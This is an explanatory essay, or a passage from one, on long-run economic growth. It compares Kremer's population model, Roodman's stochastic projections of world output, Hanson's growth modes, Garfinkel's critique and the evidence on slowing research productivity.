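| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
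| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the skill of making bone tools. On Flinders Island, with about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

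Kremer calculated that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Those odds assume that nothing else about a large region helps its technology. But a large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates, so size might have mattered even if the number of inventors didn't.

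The predicted densities are less convincing than the ranking. The formula gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. It matches the Old World only if population growth responds to population more than six times as strongly as it did in Kremer's historical data. Kremer suggested that he might have set the starting population too low, or been wrong to treat sub-Saharan Africa as part of one connected Old World. Changing both assumptions raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2 people per square kilometre. Still, this comparison is the best evidence that population growth helped cause technological progress, because it looks at different places at the same date instead of relying on two quantities that both rose over time.

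### Roodman's random histories

Kremer's model explains population, but output matters more once people can get richer without having more children. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a similar idea to GWP. He wrote the paper in June 2020 and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026, and its data stop in 2019. In simplified form, his model is:

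growth rate = s × GWP^B + δ + random shocks

The first term represents reinvestment. Society spends part of its output on what makes it productive, such as equipment, children and knowledge. The second term, δ, is a constant gain or loss, such as the decay of buildings or forgotten skills. The third covers accidents of history, such as an epidemic or a lucky invention.

Roodman writes the full model as a stochastic differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes from moment to moment when chance is involved. With Y for GWP:

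dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The dt term is the predictable change over a tiny interval of time. The dW is a tiny random step, and σ sets how large the shocks are. A shock changes the level of GWP, which then changes all later growth. Running the equation many times from the same starting point therefore produces many different histories, including ones where the wheel is invented a thousand years early or never. Roodman chose the square-root term because it lets him calculate the probabilities exactly. But B then affects the size of the shocks as well as the speed of growth, so the model may give a wrong estimate of how much of history was luck.

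Kremer's method treated the error in each period as a separate addition to growth. Roodman tested both methods on artificial histories in which he knew the true value of B. Both methods gave estimates close to the true value on average, but those from Kremer's method varied nearly three times as widely.

Roodman estimated historical gross world product (GWP) by multiplying estimates of population and income per person, in 1990 prices. GWP rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people each lived on the equivalent of about $400 a year, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The table compares average growth in his data over each period with the growth his fitted equation gives, leaving out shocks, at the period's starting and ending levels of GWP.

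| Period | Actual average growth per year | Fitted growth, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 0.02% to 0.16% |
| 1 CE to 1500 | 0.08% | 0.16% to 0.32% |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.3% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% to 1.7% |
| 1950 to 2000 | 3.9% | 1.7% to 4.9% |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 4.9% to 7.1% |

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is far enough above zero for his tests to reject exponential growth decisively. His other choices of data gave values from 0.43 to 0.63. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because language may have changed how technology develops, which would make it unwise to fit one equation to the periods before and after. When he started in one million BCE instead, the fitted model implied a 98% chance that humanity would never take off. Either our ancestors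 were extremely lucky or the model leaves out something important, which Roodman thinks is surely true.

Other work on GWP supports a similar value. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, using economist Bradford DeLong's figures, finds that each doubling of the world economy multiplied the amount it added per year by about 2.8 to 3.4, which puts B between 0.5 and 0.75. For population, Roodman's estimate is 0.56, about half of Kremer's. Roodman uses a different method, and his data include several more decades of falling birth rates. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but all these estimates are well above zero.

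When Roodman simulated thousands of histories from 10,000 BCE onwards, actual GWP mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles, partly because he had fitted the model to the same data. In a harder test, which predicts each observation from the one before, the errors don't look random. Growth was higher than expected for 1820, 1870 and 1913, and the observations from 1960 onwards fall lower and lower in the predicted range. Both patterns became clearer when Roodman fitted the model only to data from before each observation. The model captures the long acceleration, but it doesn't account for the Industrial Revolution or the comparatively steady growth of recent decades. Hanson explains the same record as a few separate periods of exponential growth.

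Models of this kind are harder to fit to income per person. Sibani and Rasmussen (2020), in *Human wealth evolution*, proposed a loop in which wealth pays for things like roads, printing and telephones, which help people cooperate and so create more wealth. They fitted the model to about eight centuries of GDP per person, and the fitted curves reach infinity in 2026 for the UK, 2045 for France and 2023 for Sweden. Roodman had less success with a longer series for France. When he ran his fitted model from 10,000 BCE, half of the simulated histories had exploded by about 6600 BCE. Income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then shot up within a few centuries, and a single smooth curve can't easily fit both periods. Sibani and Rasmussen's data start in the late Middle Ages, so they leave out most of the flat period.

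### How the doublings add up

The preferred version of Roodman's model gives a median explosion year of 2047, meaning world output reaches infinity by then in half of the simulated futures. Doubling times make it easier to see why the date is so early.

When B is 0.55, each doubling of GWP takes 1 ÷ 2^0.55, or about 68%, as long as the one before. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which took 19 years. If the pattern held from there, the next doublings would take about 13, 9, 6 and 4 years, and so on. For an endless series that shrinks by a constant ratio, the total is the first term divided by 1 minus the ratio:

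13 ÷ (1 − 0.683) ≈ 41 years

Counting from 2019, that gives 2060, which is 13 years later than Roodman's date even though B is the same. The difference comes from the starting speed. On a curve like this, without shocks, the time left is:

time to infinity = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

At the 2019 level of GWP, Roodman's fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, which would make GWP infinite in about 25 years. The random shocks delay the median date slightly, to 2047. But actual growth had fallen below the fitted curve, averaging only 3.7% a year since 2000. A curve that doubles in exactly 19 years and has a B of 0.55 would be growing by about 4.4% a year at the end of that period, which leaves 41 years until infinity. GWP in Roodman's data grew even more slowly in 2019, by only 2.9%, and starting from that rate would put infinity in about 2082.

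So the date depends heavily on whether one trusts the long-run curve or recent growth. It also depends on when someone does the calculation. Using data only up to 2000, Roodman's model gave a median date of 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved that to 2047, so infinity was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. His other choices of data gave dates from 2041 to 2073.

### What infinity means

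Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047 or any other year, because it would violate the laws of physics. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model has been applied outside the conditions it describes, and that something it leaves out will become important before then.

He suggests three possibilities. First, real investment and invention take time, whereas the equation lets every gain feed back instantly. Correcting this would keep output finite, as a minimum generation time does in Ord's work, but output could still become enormous. Second, the model assumes that people go on investing in the same way however strange their circumstances become. Third, it leaves out natural resources and the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

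Roodman simulated an economy in which resources renew themselves slowly and production uses them up. Growth accelerated as before, but as the explosion approached, resources plummeted and output soon fell to zero. The simulation shows that the feedback that drives an explosion can also drive a collapse. Roodman doesn't offer this as a prediction, partly because people would probably react before it happened.

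This is why Roodman interprets infinity as a warning of instability. In another simulation, technology, equipment, population and skills all depend on output. He ran it twice, changing the starting values of everything except population by about 0.3%. One economy shrank, while the other barely changed for a long time and then exploded. In models like this, steady growth requires an exact balance that is very unlikely to occur by chance. Standard economic models get steady growth by assuming that something, such as technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model.

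On this argument, steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. But in at least one rich country, the United States, output per person has grown at a remarkably steady pace since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. Roodman accepts that this may continue, though he thinks it could also be a temporary departure from a longer acceleration, or the start of a slowdown.

Predicting instability is much safer than predicting a date, because either a boom or a collapse would confirm it. The prediction would look wrong if population growth slowed or stopped this century and the world economy settled into growth of 2.5% a year or less, which is the more conventional forecast.

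## Was it one smooth acceleration or a few jumps, and can the data tell?

The long-run record could reflect a few jumps rather than one smooth acceleration. Growth may have been steady for thousands of years at a time, speeding up only when people found a new way to live, such as farming. If so, civilisation has been through a few explosions but isn't necessarily in one now.

### Hanson's growth modes

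The main attempt to model history this way is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Hanson described two million years of GWP as a series of growth modes, in each of which the world economy doubled at regular intervals. Most of his 54 data points come from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998).

Hanson first tried adding several exponentials. Suppose one part of the economy doubles every 900 years, and another part, a million times smaller, doubles every 15 years. At first the total grows at about the slow rate, because the small part barely affects it. After about 300 years the small part overtakes the large one, and the total's growth then approaches the fast rate. The total accelerates even though each part grows at a constant rate. Hanson's best fit of this kind had four exponentials, with doubling times of about 230,000, 860, 58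 and 15 years. He found the 58-year one hard to interpret, because it seemed only to make the last transition more gradual.

He therefore tried a second formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how sudden the change is. When a is 1, the formula is a simple sum. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and a higher a shifts the weight to the new mode more quickly. For the change from hunting to farming, Hanson estimated a at 2.4, which gives farming 84% of the weight once its output is twice that of hunting. For the change to industry he estimated 0.094, which gives industry only 61% of the weight even when its output is a hundred times that of the old mode. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers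 and hunters competing for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

| Mode | Start of dominance | Doubling time | Times faster than the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million BCE | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | about 150 |
| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years | about 250 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 145 |

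The first row measures the size of the largest animal brains, not economic growth. Hanson included it because he thought an economy couldn't begin until large enough brains existed. The date in the last row was a forecast at the time, and it comes from the very gradual transition in the second formula.

Both formulas fit the data with an average error of less than 2%. The best single hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But each of Hanson's formulas has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three, so one would expect his to fit better whether or not history moved in jumps.

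### The next jump

Hanson then considered a possible next mode. If it were faster than industry by one of the three ratios in the table, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range of doubling times, from about 18 days to four years. To estimate when the jump might come, Hanson assumed that industry would multiply GWP by about as much as an earlier mode had. With the CES formula, this gave dates of 1976, 1996 and 2072, two of which had already passed.

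In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days within the next century. The evidence is weak because it consists of three ratios, one of which is about animal brains. Hanson also tested his formulas by fitting them to data from before 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that GWP would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold growth. The CES formula, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth.

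Both formulas have since overestimated growth. The CES version implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020 and the sum about 4.7%, but actual growth averaged only 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

If Hanson is right about modes, the present looks very different from how it looks on Roodman's curve. Inside a mode, the scale exponent B is 0, so growth stays steady until the next jump, and past growth gives little clue about when that will be. (The CES version is less clear-cut, because the change to industry is so slow that growth would still be rising in 2100.)

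However, jumps don't rule out feedback. Hanson suggested that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy might have more chances to discover one. Either way, growth within one mode would help bring about the next. In Hanson's figures, GWP grew about 480-fold during the hunting mode, and the growth rate then rose about 240-fold. The numbers for farming are similar. Over the long run, his series of jumps approximates a hyperbola with B at about 0.9.

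Roodman argues that Hanson's approach also leads to a singularity, because if every mode is over a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, even an endless series of modes takes a finite time. He also points out that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means every economic revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. An industrial sector that overtook the rest of the economy in 1903, and had always doubled every 15 years, would have produced far less than a trillionth of a cent a year in the time of Christ. Hanson's idea of a minimum size avoids this problem, but it isn't part of the formulas he fitted.

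### Garfinkel's critique

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and concluded that a single transition explains the data at least as well as smooth acceleration does.

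Garfinkel estimated B from population figures starting in 10,000 BCE, then repeated this with later and later end dates. Until the end date reached about 1750, he couldn't distinguish B from 0, though it was clearly below 1. With data up to 1700, for example, the plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, B usually came out above 0, but mostly because of a single period, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

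The population figures that De Long took from Kremer show why that period matters so much.

| Period | Population | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 4 million to 5 million | 0.004% |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 5 million to 170 million | 0.07% |
| 1 CE to 1500 | 170 million to 425 million | 0.06% |
| 1500 to 1800 | 425 million to 900 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 to 1950 | 900 million to 2.5 billion | 0.7% |

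The population's growth rate rises sharply after 5000 BCE and again after 1500, but not in the 6,500 years between, although the population grew 85-fold in that time. If a smooth curve with B at 0.55, Roodman's preferred value for GWP, matched the second row of the table, the population would have reached its 1500 level by about the year 330, barring bad luck.

A positive estimate of B from the whole record shows that growth became faster, which everyone in this debate accepts, but not whether it did so gradually or in jumps. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards. Its growth rate changes only once, but the usual method would still find that B is above 0.

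Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon studies, in which archaeologists date charcoal and human remains from a region and take more finds from a period as a sign that more people lived there. Most of the graphs show a sudden spike in population, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming, followed by little growth or even decline. That looks more like a jump than a hyperbola. But Garfinkel relied on the published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own, and he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that they were no help at all in deciding between the two views.

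Garfinkel leans towards a jump partly for reasons that don't depend on these figures. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with perhaps 30 times as many people and similarly advanced technology, made little technical progress in the same period. This is hard to explain with a theory in which larger populations have more ideas. Farming societies were also limited by getting nearly all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and coal removed that limit. Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade made British wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that saved labour.

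### How people estimate ancient output

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE, let alone its output. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) compared six sets of population estimates and found that all relied on educated guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the source of many later figures, based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today. They joked that they had occasionally pulled figures out of the sky. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

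Some of these guesses already assume the growth pattern that researchers want to test. According to Newberry, the demographer John Durand gave most of Colin Clark's estimates his lowest grade because they came from assumed growth rates instead of evidence about the time and place. Another demographer, Jean-Noël Biraben, explained that he drew a curve through published figures and extended it into the past. Fitting a growth curve to numbers like these may only recover the curve that an earlier researcher assumed.

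The agreement among the estimates doesn't help much either, because they are mostly copied from one another. De Long noticed how close they were and warned that this meant "just that they are the same", not that they were correct.

Genetic evidence is more independent, but one commenter on Garfinkel's essay explained that geneticists estimate "effective" rather than actual population size. Effective size depends on how varied people's ancestry is, so if one tribe wiped out another and then multiplied, it could shrink while the actual population grew. This is a problem for Hanson's hunting mode, since he took its starting population of about ten thousand from genetic research.

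De Long estimated output by multiplying the number of people by an estimate of income per person. Reliable income figures began only in 1820. From then until the Second World War, he found that each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 prices. He assumed that the same relationship held throughout earlier history and used it to estimate incomes before 1820. If the population grew by 0.1% a year, his method gives an income per person about $117 higher than if it didn't grow. So if a guess about population is wrong, the income figure will probably be wrong too.

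De Long also multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four, because he reckoned that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist then. He called this choice "somewhat arbitrary". It raises the growth in GWP between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold. Hanson used the adjusted series, which is partly why his industrial mode looks faster.

Before 1800, the shape of the gross world product (GWP) curve depends far more on guesses about population than on guesses about income per person. In De Long's preferred series, population rises 225-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1800, while income per person only about doubles. The early part of the GWP curve therefore mostly reflects population, so it can't provide much independent support for a pattern found in population data.

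### The replies to Garfinkel

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that it often tested the wrong value of B. Kremer had found a B of about 1, so Garfinkel focused on whether the growth rate rose in strict proportion to size. But any B above 0 implies an eventual explosion, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55, so evidence against a B of 1 does not rule out an explosion. He suggested "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" as a better title.

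Garfinkel accepted this. He said he had started by testing for 1 and never fully switched over, partly because the radiocarbon graphs are too rough to separate 0 from anything much smaller than 1. His result for population up to 1700 still holds after the correction, but it is less decisive than it first seems, because the range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes both steady growth and values that would eventually produce an explosion.

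Roodman also wanted both sides to say what would count as a bad fit, since any curve fits any data if one attributes every mismatch to chance. The test is whether the mismatches look random, and Kremer had at least checked that. Roodman's own model did only moderately well. When he fitted it to GWP up to 1700, it gave roughly a 10% chance of an outcome as extreme as the actual level in 1820. He said he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but he hadn't seen a simple theory that would produce such episodes.

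The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 were too poor to use, but pointed out that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against smooth acceleration, since growth in those centuries was slower than a smooth curve would predict. The remaining data show slow growth long ago, faster growth later and a clear acceleration after 1500, where the data are better. Christiano thought that a series of three exponentials fitted the centuries after 1500 terribly. He also argued that people take the jumps seriously mainly because of traditional stories about revolutions, which rest on the same sort of guesswork as the population figures.

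Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like one exponential taking over from another. American crops such as maize and potatoes also raised populations in Europe and China after 1500, an unusual event that could disguise any underlying trend. This is a fair defence, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a transition that can have any shape can fit almost any record.

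Holden Karnofsky, then Roodman's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that past data are "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. He thought that if the jumps turned out to be real, his wider argument for taking explosive growth this century seriously would be somewhat weaker but would still hold. Garfinkel came close to agreeing on that point. He wrote that if growth has already jumped twice, a simple extrapolation would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%.

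### Three breaks in productivity

In *Additive Growth* (2023), the economist Thomas Philippon found jumps in the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Economists use TFP as a stand-in for technology. Philippon measured its yearly rise as an amount instead of a percentage. On this measure, TFP in the leading economy rose by roughly the same amount each year for long periods, and the pace changed only three times.

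| Period | Yearly gain, as a share of the 1930 level |
|---|---|
| Before 1650 | about 0 |
| 1650 to 1830 | 0.105% |
| 1830 to 1930 | 0.46% |
| After 1930 | 4.18% |

Philippon links the break around 1830 to the industrial revolutions, and the one around 1930 to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine. Between breaks, growth is linear and B is −1, which is lower than the 0 of Hanson's modes.

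The earlier breaks rest on what Philippon calls "heroic assumptions". He had no TFP figures before 1890, so he used British income per person and assumed that people's working hours hadn't changed. They probably worked more after 1650, which would make technology seem to improve when it hadn't. His series also switches from Britain to the United States in 1930, the same year as the largest break. The switch alone could have produced that break, but he also found one in 1933 when he tested the American figures separately.

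Philippon's dates don't match Hanson's, whose sum of exponentials has new modes taking over in 1730 and 1903. They don't necessarily contradict each other, since Philippon's series covers technology in the leading country and Hanson's covers world output. A new technique can transform British factories decades before it has much effect on world output.

### What could settle the question

Three or four transitions are too few to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. If researchers can choose the date and size of each jump, they can fit a few jumps to almost any rising curve. Smooth growth with random shocks can also look like a series of jumps. When Christiano experimented with models of that kind, two unrelated exponentials joined together often seemed to fit well, even though he knew the underlying process was smooth.

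People also disagree about how many transitions there were. Roodman mentions that François Meyer, who proposed a law of acceleration in 1947, identified upswings in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, argued that every improvement gives a boost that eventually runs out, as when the last farm that can use a tractor has bought one. When such boosts come close together, the total looks like a smooth exponential. So growth could come in jumps in every industry and still look smooth for the world as a whole.

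Better estimates of early populations would help. On Kremer's figures, population grew by an average of 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If there were actually 230 million people in the year 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates would be the same. Christiano thought the true error could easily be larger than that. But if B was 0.55 throughout, growth should have become about 11 times faster between 5000 BCE and 1500. Even a fairly rough record could reveal a change of that size, as long as its makers hadn't assumed a growth rate in advance.

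Separate regions could provide more transitions to study. People took up intensive farming at different times in different places, so each region is a partly independent trial. If the population growth rate in most regions jumped soon after farming began and then levelled off, that would favour distinct growth modes over one smooth acceleration. This test works only if archaeologists dated the start of farming from something other than the rise in population, and Christiano suspected that some had not. Regions are less useful for studying the Industrial Revolution, because later countries could copy Britain.

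Researchers could also compare how well each model predicts data it hasn't seen, as Hanson roughly did with his 1900 cut-off. This is fairer than comparing how closely they fit the past, because extra adjustable numbers help a model fit chance events in the past but don't help it forecast new ones. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) runs this kind of test on American TFP since 1890. It uses an exponential model and a straight-line model to forecast ten years ahead from each date, estimating the trend only from earlier figures, and scores each model by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The scores were inconclusive until about 1960, partly because neither model could predict the jump in the 1930s, even though there were by then seventy years of mostly annual figures. For the whole period before 1500, De Long had only 32 population figures, most of them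 guesses.

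## Why did growth stop accelerating after the 1960s?

World population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9%, according to Our World in Data. Economic growth began to slow at about the same time. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s, fast enough to double every 14 years, but by only about 3% a year in the 2010s. In June 2025 the World Bank (2025) expected growth to average 2.5% in the 2020s, which would double output every 28 years and make the decade the slowest since the 1960s.

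Population and output are still growing, but their growth rates have fallen while their levels have risen, so the scale exponent, B, seems to have turned negative. World output is now roughly seven times what it was in the mid-1960s. If B had stayed at 0.55, Roodman's long-run estimate, output growth would have risen from 5% a year to nearly 15%.

More recent figures look similar. World output grew by 2.9% in 2025, according to The Standard's *World Bank cuts global growth outlook*, and the World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* projects 2.5% for 2026. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF gives more weight to poorer countries, many of which are growing quickly, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the World Bank's.

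Slower population growth accounts for a bit less than half of the fall in output growth. Output growth is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. Population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts growth in 2026 at 0.83%. Subtracting population growth from output growth leaves growth in output per person of a little over 3% a year in the 1960s and about 1.6% in the 2020s.

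The comparison also depends on which decades are chosen. In the 1960s Japan and much of Europe were still catching up with the United States, which temporarily raised world growth. The 2020s began with a pandemic, and the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, also blames trade disputes, debt and weak investment for slow growth. Growth in developing economies fell from 5.9% a year in the 2000s to 5.1% in the 2010s and 3.7% in the 2020s. A bad decade for trade is weak evidence of whether inventions are getting harder to make, so the sixty-year decline is better evidence than the last few years.

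### When population left the curve

Von Foerster's "doomsday" formula gives a population for every year up to 2026. The table compares those figures with the actual mid-year populations, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |

Observers give different dates for when population departed from the formula. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the model's prediction in 1994, but concluded that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993, while a blog post called *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break at about 2000. These dates are compatible, because population fell below the curve in the mid-1990s and the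 gap took a few more years to become obvious.

In 1963 the formula implied growth of about 1.6%, well below the actual 2.3%, so population got ahead of the formula's prediction, which took decades to catch up. By then the growth rate had been falling for thirty years, which anyone tracking only population size would have missed.

The UN projected in 2024 that the world's population would rise from about 8.3 billion in 2026 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it to peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026). They think the world's birth rate may fall in 2026 below the level needed for each generation to replace itself.

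### Output stops turning into people

The main explanation for the turn is that higher output stopped producing more people, which broke the loop in Kremer's model.

Kremer had expected technology to outpace population growth eventually, since a population can't double much faster than once a generation. England and the Netherlands may have reached this stage around 1650, although repeated plagues had also held down their populations.

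Birth rates then fell as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Parents who could afford more children chose to have fewer, partly because schooling is expensive and careers are hard to combine with a large family. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this choice. Millions of couples have since slowed population growth without the social mechanism that von Foerster's team proposed.

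Society spent much of the extra output on machines instead. These made up for the missing labour, since a tractor can replace several farmhands, but a tractor can't invent anything, as a farmhand's daughter might have. Society could still use extra output to produce more, but that output no longer automatically led to more inventors.

*End of the world in 2026?* instead explains the slowdown by a limit on resources, which von Foerster's model lacked. Human population growth would then have slowed like that of fruit flies running out of food. This fits poorly with the fact that birth rates fell first in rich countries with plenty to eat. Income can't fully explain the decline either, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that birth rates are now also falling quickly in poorer countries and among less educated people.

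Timing is a more serious problem for the population account. A fall in births in 1970 would not have reduced the number of new researchers until the 1990s, yet growth in output per person slowed well before then. The number of researchers also kept rising, because a growing share of people went into research. The broken link can explain why growth would stop accelerating, but not why it fell while research expanded, unless research was also becoming less productive.

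### More researchers for the same progress

Research productivity is the growth in technology per unit of research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured it by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a rise in pay alone wouldn't count as more research.

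The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, or about 35% growth a year. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, while the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell to about a fifth. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

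The phrase "harder to find" suggests that people have already made the easy discoveries, but Jones and colleagues mention two other possible reasons. Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argued in 2023 that knowledge now spreads less easily from one firm to another. If they are right, good ideas may be as common as ever but take longer to reach, or benefit fewer companies.

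Alexey Guzey and others also argued in 2021 that the result depends on how one measures productivity. Suppose 100 researchers add 2 units a year to a technology that stands at 100, so it grows by 2%. Once it reaches 200, the same 100 researchers still add 2 units a year, but that is now only 1% growth. Their productivity has halved if one measures it by percentage growth, but hasn't changed if one measures it by units added.

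For chips, measuring progress by the number of transistors added instead of by percentage growth reverses the result. A chip had a few thousand transistors in the early 1970s and billions by 2014, so each researcher was adding far more transistors by the end of that period. Percentages seem the better measure, because a thousand extra transistors would greatly improve the first chip but barely affect the last, though this is a judgement about what progress in chips means.

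The criticism matters less for the economy as a whole. Even if American technology has improved by the same amount every year since the 1930s, 23 times as much research now goes into producing that amount. Counting improvements in units instead of percentages reduces the estimated fall in research productivity from about 41-fold to about 23-fold. Jones and colleagues, who favour counting in units, accept that this doesn't solve the puzzle.

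A better objection is that the figure of 23 probably overstates how much total effort has risen. Formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity, as Jones and colleagues note, and is usually missing from records before the Second World War. An engineer who improved a production line in 1935 may not have been counted as a researcher, while someone doing the same work in 2015 may well have been. Still, the decline would disappear only if total effort had hardly risen at all.

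### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Charles Jones had proposed an equation in 1995 that connects the number of researchers to the difficulty of finding ideas:

yearly gain in A = c × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. If φ is 1, each researcher adds a fixed percentage to technology. If φ is 0, each adds a fixed amount. If φ is below 0, each adds a shrinking amount as technology advances, because the remaining problems are harder.

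Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × L × A^(φ−1)

When φ is below 1, the last term shrinks as technology improves. Growth can stay steady only if L rises quickly enough to cancel that out, which requires:

growth rate of L = (1 − φ) × growth rate of A

For example, if φ is 0, the number of researchers must grow by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, to keep technology growing by 2% a year. If φ is −2, the number of researchers must grow by 6% a year, doubling every 12 years. If φ is 0 and the number of researchers stops growing, technology improves by the same absolute amount each year, so a growth rate that started at 2% would fall to 1% after 50 years and keep falling.

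Economists call this model semi-endogenous. Research within the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on something the model takes as given, usually population growth. A country can exceed that rate for a while by moving a larger share of its workers into research, but the share can't exceed 100%. If 1% of workers were researchers and their number grew three percentage points a year faster than the workforce, every worker would be a researcher in about 154 years.

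The same equation shows how a civilisation could accelerate for thousands of years and then slow down. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology leads to m% more researchers. Growth then speeds up if m is greater than 1 − φ and slows down if it is smaller. In Kremer's farming loop, described earlier, m was 3, so growth would accelerate for any φ above −2. Once better technology no longer leads to more people, m drops towards 0, and growth slows for any φ below 1. Ideas could therefore have been getting harder to find all along, with a growing population more than making up for it, rather than suddenly becoming harder to find in the 1960s.

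The American figures allow a rough estimate of φ. Philippon estimates that technology has gained 4.18% of its 1930 level each year since 1930, which implies a rise of about 4.5-fold by 2015. If the yearly gain stayed constant while research effort rose 23-fold, each unit of effort was producing 1/23 as much by the end, which requires a φ of about −2. On these numbers, research effort rose by about 2% for each 1% improvement in technology, when steady growth needed about 3%.

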